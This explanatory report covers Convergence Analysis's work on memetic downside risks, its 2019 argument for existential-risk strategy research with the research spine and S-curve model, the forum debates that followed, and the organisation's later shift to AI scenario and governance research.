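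According to the post, people simplified the idea as they repeated it and lost the context of 80,000 Hours' other advice, and the distorted versions then spread more because they were easier to remember and the media found them more attention-grabbing. 80,000 Hours' own statement is good evidence of the harm but not of this explanation. Nobody traced which versions spread, and people may simply have remembered the most unusual thing 80,000 Hours recommended.

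The post describes four directions in which ideas tend to evolve:

| Direction | Why these versions spread | How they can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | They are easier to remember, explain and understand | People take earning to give as 80,000 Hours' main advice |
| Salience | They stand out, especially if they are frightening | A researcher's careful warning about AI turns into headlines about extinction within 20 years, and people take AI safety less seriously |
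| Usefulness | They help people achieve their goals | Better research methods also speed up dangerous technologies |
| Perceived usefulness | They seem to help, and it is hard to check | A tentative result about a cancer treatment becomes a definite cure and draws resources away from better options |

Usefulness differs from the other directions of memetic evolution in the post. According to the post, evolution towards usefulness should be good in the vast majority of cases, and its example of research methods covers a large part of the history of science. The concept of differential progress already covers the problem raised by this example, and it makes little difference there whether the methods spread by memetic selection or because people deliberately improved them. A better example is usefulness for social signalling. If people adopt political beliefs partly to show loyalty to a group,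 more extreme beliefs may spread even when they are inaccurate.

Memetic downside risks overlap with information hazards, but neither category includes the other. Claims about alternative medicine may spread because they are simpler and more impressive than those of mainstream medicine. If they are false and do harm, they are a memetic downside risk but not an information hazard, which requires true information. A pathogen's genetic sequence is an information hazard even if the person who receives it never repeats or alters it. The two categories overlap when true information does unintended harm because of how it evolves.

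The practical advice in Convergence's post mostly comes from existing discussions, as does its main example, the distortion of earning to give. One of its main remedies, the "fidelity model", was already the Centre for Effective Altruism's response to such problems. The model favours academic publications and local, in-person conversations over mass media and arguments on Twitter.

The post on memetic downside risk described many of its claims as "somewhat speculative" and called for research on how often ideas evolve in each direction and how often this does harm. It also acknowledged that two common criticisms of memetics had some relevance to the post: that many of the field's insights are common sense, and that many of its claims lack evidence.

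### The dispute over "memetic hazard"

Convergence originally wanted to call memetic downside risks "memetic hazards". Shortly before its post came out, another LessWrong writer used that term for information that harms the person who knows it. Aird objected in the comments that the term sounded like a name for a broader category, harm from ideas that spread and evolve. He added that he was revising Convergence's earlier work on "meme hazards" and had hoped to use the term in a post due that week.

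Will Bradshaw, who worked on information hazards, objected strongly to Convergence's plan to give "memetic hazard" a new meaning. The term already had an established meaning, which he thought came from SCP, a collaborative horror-fiction project, and people had been asking him how it related to information hazards. If Convergence redefined it, readers would have to learn two nearly identical terms for different things. He said that he and several others had already raised this about Convergence's draft posts, and that his criticism was aimed at Aird and Convergence, not at the writer of the post.

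Bradshaw also doubted that a category covering both true and false harmful information deserved a name. Aird partly agreed, but thought a term would be useful for drawing attention to how ideas mutate and how catchier versions outcompete others. He became less confident about taking over "memetic hazard" and promised to think carefully about the name. The other writer switched to "cognitohazard". Convergence's post, which Aird published on 25 February 2020, called the concept "memetic downside risk" and thanked Bradshaw in the acknowledgements for comments and edits. This was probably the most consequential feedback the idea received, though it changed the name more than the argument.

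### Who read the memetic post

The published post drew few comments. In one exchange, a participant agreed with an earlier comment and added Maslow's hierarchy of needs as another example. Maslow had presented it as somewhat speculative and allowed for exceptions, but the popular version lost those caveats. The example fits the theory well, but nobody in the exchange tested or disputed the theory.

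About a dozen later posts and comments link to it, and at least four of these are by Aird or Convergence. Two are other posts in Convergence's five-part series, *Information hazards and downside risks*. The other two are posts by Aird about donations, including the open thread *Where are you donating in 2020 and why?* (2020). Links by others include one in an annual charity review by the forum user Larks and one in a 2021 reading list on information hazards.

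The reading list is the best evidence of what an outside reader found useful. Nonlinear, a longtermist incubator, wanted to understand information hazards before it launched any projects, so an intern, Corey Wood, summarised the main posts on the subject. Wood's notes explain the method in Convergence's practical guide in some detail. The method is to consider how large an effect the information could have, then how many other people already know it or soon will. The notes on the memetic post only quote the definition.

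A spreadsheet accompanying the list gives many of its 85 entries a priority score from 0 to 10. The practical guide scored 10, Convergence's introduction to information hazards scored 8, and the memetic post scored 3, with a note that it was slightly useful for adding nuance. These scores reflect only Nonlinear's needs, but they suggest that Convergence's work on information hazards was more useful to people running projects than its theory of how ideas evolve.

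## Did the case for strategy research persuade others, and how did Convergence move to AI governance?

In 2019, before Convergence published the state-space model or BIP, Rozendal and colleagues argued that the existential risk field needed more work of this general kind, which they called strategy research and defined as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal".

### The research spine

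The article divides research into three levels, which it calls the "research spine" of effective altruism. Values research is about what people should value, and is roughly the same as ethics. It produces a high-level goal, such as minimising existential risk. Strategy research is about how best to achieve that goal, and tactics research is about how to carry out the resulting plan. For example, strategy researchers might work out how to divide money between existential risks. If their plan includes reducing competition to build human-level AI, tactics researchers might ask how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments.

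Two other kinds of research support all three levels. Informing research is the study of what the world is like. Improvement research makes other research better, for instance through the use of a model from economics or the study of how much moral philosophers should rely on intuition.

Rozendal and colleagues think that people who skip strategy research act on a strategy they have never examined. Their example is the assumption that if something seems important, you should try to persuade influential people of it. They also think facts are hard to use without a strategy. For example, someone who hears about a better method of gene writing won't know what to do differently unless they have some idea of how the technology affects the larger risks.

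The article's preferred "broad" definition of strategy research includes gathering facts to answer a strategic question. This breadth makes the case for more strategy research easier to accept, but makes it less clear what a funder who accepted the case should pay for.

### The S-curve model

Rozendal and colleagues argued that the existential risk field knew its goal but not how to reach it. They thought it had only a basic understanding of who the relevant actors were, what actions were available, what those actions would lead to and which plans were best. Discoveries such as the realisation that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks had greatly changed the field's priorities, and there could be more to find. People who acted without a good strategy could do damage that was hard to reverse. They thought research was safer because its recommendations are general and further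 from implementation, which leaves more time to correct mistakes.

They proposed that the total value of research at each level follows an S-curve, and used this to explain when a field should move on. Progress is slow at first because the problems are vague and tangled, and because researchers who are unsure of their values will often study the wrong questions. It speeds up once each good result suggests several new questions, then slows again when researchers have either answered the big questions or found them intractable. By then, research at the next level down is past its own slow start and is the better use of extra money.

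The article has no numbers, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose the first million dollars spent on strategy research adds 5 points of value, the second 20, the third 50, the fourth 20 and the fifth 5, and that tactics research follows the same pattern. A funder who has already spent four million on strategy and one million on tactics should put the next million into tactics, where it adds 20 points instead of 5. Without that first million for tactics, the next million would add only 5 points in either place. This is one way to explain why the article recommends some tactics research, and even some implementation, while strategy still has priority.

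Rozendal and colleagues drew a rule of thumb from the model: work at the most general level where new findings could still change a lot. They believed that this level was strategy for existential risk reduction, and recommended that donors fund new strategy organisations even though many projects would fail. They also used the model to answer the common complaint that effective altruists talk too much and do too little, arguing that the movement was still at the research stage and would act more as it learned more.

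The example also shows a weakness in the argument when a field is immature. The first million adds only 5 points, so its main value is making later gains possible, and those take time. Rozendal and colleagues accepted that if human-level AI is coming soon, acting on current best guesses may be better than building a strategy from the top down. But they were very uncertain about timelines and reluctant to act as if timelines were short, partly because rushed measures, such as raising the alarm without nuance, often do harm later.

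They also conceded that the field might already have enough strategic knowledge and too few people able to act on it, in which case lobbying would be a better use of money. A government about to adopt a premature AI policy could also force people to respond before they had finished thinking.

### The debate with Max

The most detailed criticism on the EA Forum came from a commenter called Max. He was usually wary of new terminology but welcomed this attempt to introduce some, because he found public writing on "macrostrategy" and "global priorities research" vague. He agreed that researchers should publish more of their informal models. His main doubt was whether more strategy research would find anything.

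Max thought very little useful strategy research could be done without input from tactics research or data, and that effective altruists had already done most of it for existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Bostrom's research group at Oxford, had put considerable resources into strategy. If more of this work were highly valuable, Max would have expected to be able to name more specific results from the previous five years. He was especially pessimistic about outside researchers sitting at their desks and asking how to divide resources between existential risks. But he credited such research with some insights, such as that risks from human activity are much higher than natural ones.

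He preferred what he called "easy wins" in informing research. These included better data on the inputs and outputs of AI research, a list of AI milestones for forecasters, interviews with American officials about how they understand AI, and a readable summary of theories about the Industrial Revolution. He thought he could list between ten and a hundred such projects. When Rozendal pointed out that nearly all the examples were about AI, Max said he had been thinking about AI most recently and strongly suspected there were easy wins in other areas.

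Rozendal and Kristoffersson conceded several of Max's points. Both agreed that the levels of the spine should inform one another, and Rozendal explained that they had presented the influence as mostly one-way for clarity. Max also objected to the claim that strategic uncertainty makes learning by interacting with the world less worthwhile, arguing that interviewing officials or working in government is informative and fairly safe. Rozendal agreed and said the article should have referred to "affecting" or "changing" the world.

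They still thought the research could succeed. Kristoffersson agreed that strategy research with no data at all wouldn't be useful, but thought that a small amount of data and tactics research could support a lot of valuable work. Max had compared the useful activity to executives debating their company's strategy, which he was reluctant to call research. Rozendal replied that good company strategies draw on a lot of research, and that companies can also use profits to judge whether a strategy is working, which existential risk organisations can't. Rozendal was about to become a summer intern at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and planned to study almost exactly the question Max thought unpromising for outside researchers.

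Max had also asked for past examples of valuable strategy research and for Convergence's own plans. Kristoffersson called these very good points and said he was considering follow-up posts on concrete projects and a research agenda. He also said that the basic ideas of existential risk reduction had themselves come from research. Max accepted this but thought researchers had since found nearly all the crucial considerations that such research could reliably uncover. (A crucial consideration is one that could radically change the value of a major goal.) He believed many more existed but doubted that anyone could find them this way. He told Kristoffersson "you could prove me wrong" by producing valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson hoped to do so "sooner rather than later", but warned that foundational research may need time.

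The S-curve model can't settle this disagreement because it is consistent with both views. Convergence placed strategy research near the bottom of the curve, where progress is slow because nobody has organised the field yet, while Max in effect placed it near the top, where progress is slow because the remaining questions are intractable. A shortage of recent results from FHI fits either view. Max's argument is still stronger, because a funder needs some reason to expect the fast middle phase, and the article's main examples of past success were the discoveries that founded the field.

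### Should strategy work be public?

On LessWrong, where Rozendal and colleagues also posted the article, the debate was mostly about secrecy. Wei Dai, who was interested in AI strategy but worked outside the main groups, had heard that people at places like FHI and OpenAI did a "fair bit" of strategy work in private documents. Based on the article's acknowledgements, he thought Rozendal and colleagues weren't part of those discussions either. He saw three options: join the private discussions, push to make them public, or start a separate public one. He favoured the third if money and information hazards were no obstacle, because groups that work in different ways have different blind spots. He noted that Bitcoin came out of an informal online forum.

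Rozendal agreed, and thought that a few researchers with an engaged audience would be enough to keep a public field going. He said such a field would get feedback from more people and let outsiders learn enough to contribute. He added that his understanding of information hazards was limited and that his view might change drastically. Kristoffersson preferred semi-independent teams that kept in some contact, and thought ten active people could sustain a lively discussion. He argued that if people could discuss Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in public, they could also discuss the non-hazardous parts of strategy.

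Another commenter, apparently the researcher Jan Kulveit, argued that public strategy work probably does more harm than good, because good work runs into information hazards and bad work creates confusion. He expected prudent funders to stay away from it. Rozendal answered with two public works he considered both good and beneficial: Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* and a paper on the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many people can each take a risky action alone, the most optimistic one may go ahead. In a reply listed under Kulveit's name in *All of Siebe's Comments + Replies*, Rozendal's LessWrong comment history, Kulveit distinguished public results from a public process. He said a private process can lead to good publications, and he doubted that any public discussion had led to Drexler's.

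Rozendal's examples show that publishing finished strategy research can be worthwhile, which Kulveit didn't deny. But the article also urged researchers to post provisional ideas that weren't ready for academic journals, and Rozendal's examples don't support that. Wei Dai's example of Bitcoin is better evidence for working in the open, although Bitcoin isn't strategy research and many people would dispute that it has been good for the world. The article had already named information hazards and confusion as possible harms, so the two sides mainly disagreed about how large those harms were.

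Another critic was confused about why strategy research should be public, why the article seemed to imply that nobody was doing it privately, and how it could be valuable when people are so bad at predicting existential risks. Kristoffersson replied that the article encouraged people to share their ideas unless they posed information hazards, and that it called for more strategy research without denying that private work existed. He said that one purpose of strategy research was to improve prediction. He accepted that it may be very hard to tell in advance what will do harm, and said this was why Convergence was prioritising research on handling information hazards. Convergence published its series on information hazards and downside risks the following year.

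Even people who wanted a public discussion had trouble starting one. Wei Dai had been posting his own strategic ideas but got little response from people who worked on strategy professionally. Kristoffersson attributed this largely to incentives and habit, since researchers at FHI or OpenAI could already get quick feedback from colleagues and didn't see LessWrong as their main peer group.

### Who took up the argument

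Some readers of the article already agreed with it. One welcomed it because it addressed a question they had asked on the forum, about whether effective altruists undervalued research on how to do research. Another thought donors would struggle to judge such abstract work and would fund only arguments that were easy to follow, leaving the world prepared only for dangers that many people can understand. This reader wanted the richest foundations to occasionally spend a million dollars on projects most people think are crazy. The comment supports the article's advice to donors, but the difficulty of judging abstract work also suggests why few would follow it.

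The documented uses of the spine come from Convergence itself. In January 2020, *Four components of strategy research*, by MichaelA, Shovelain and colleagues, repeated the definition and the diagram and divided strategy research into four parts. Its four authors included all three who wrote the original article.

The more substantial use is a list of "crucial questions for longtermists", which Aird compiled for Convergence Analysis, partly from ideas and earlier writing by Shovelain and Kristoffersson. Aird reproduces the spine and places the list at its strategy level. He assumes longtermism, mostly leaves ethics aside, and concentrates on questions where different answers would lead longtermists to act differently. Under each topic, he breaks broad questions into narrower ones. For example, the section on the timing of work and donations starts with how people's leverage over the future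 will change, then moves to how neglected longtermist causes will be in later years.

Several people outside Convergence commented on a draft, including Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours and the economist Phil Trammell. After publication, a reader with a background in population biology responded to the question about the smallest human population that could survive. The reader thought genetics was probably less important to humanity's recovery than other factors, and discussed a case with 10,000 survivors scattered in about a hundred groups. Rozendal had hoped that public work would let people outside the field contribute, and this response was a small example of that.

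The list also includes the question that divided Max and Kristoffersson, which is how often people have discovered new risks, interventions and causes in the past and how that rate is changing. A falling rate would support Max's view. Convergence Analysis left answering the list's questions to future work. The list is useful early-phase work by the standard of the S-curve model, because it organises a field and identifies its main questions. It is less clearly the kind of result Max had asked for, since a list of open questions doesn't show that anyone can answer them.

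### The move to AI governance

In 2024, Convergence relaunched as an institute for AI scenario and governance research. It examined different ways advanced AI might develop and surveyed how the United States, the European Union and China were governing AI. Later that year it held Threshold 2030, a conference on how rapid AI progress might affect the economy. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, because if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, the other would have a strong reason to use force to stop its rival from building it.

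This looks like the path the S-curve model recommends, from broad strategy to more concrete questions. The 2019 article used trust between the American and Chinese governments as its example of a tactical question. It also advised people working on AI policy to focus on the near and medium term, where mistakes would do less lasting damage. A survey of current regulation fits that advice.

However, under the model, an organisation should move on when the big strategic questions are solved or have proved intractable, and neither seems to have happened. Most of the questions on Aird's list are still open. The move fits at least as well with the article's caveat that people who expect human-level AI soon should act on their best guesses. An organisation might also turn to governance because governments had become interested in AI or because the work was easier to fund. The order of events is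 consistent with all of these explanations.

In one respect, the move brought Convergence closer to Max's view. A survey of AI regulation gathers facts about a specific subject, much like the easy wins he recommended in 2019, though no one has shown that his comments influenced the choice. The scenario work is closer to the original programme, since the 2019 article listed asking how the future might develop as a requirement for strategic clarity. The article also tentatively suggested that "AI governance" covers both AI strategy and AI policy. By that definition, Convergence had narrowed its subject to AI without giving up strategy.

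In 2025, Shovelain worked on bounded AI, meaning AI systems with deliberate limits on what they can do. Whether bounded AI is a workable alternative to unrestricted general AI is a strategic question in the 2019 sense, because the answer would affect which technical research and regulations are worth pursuing.
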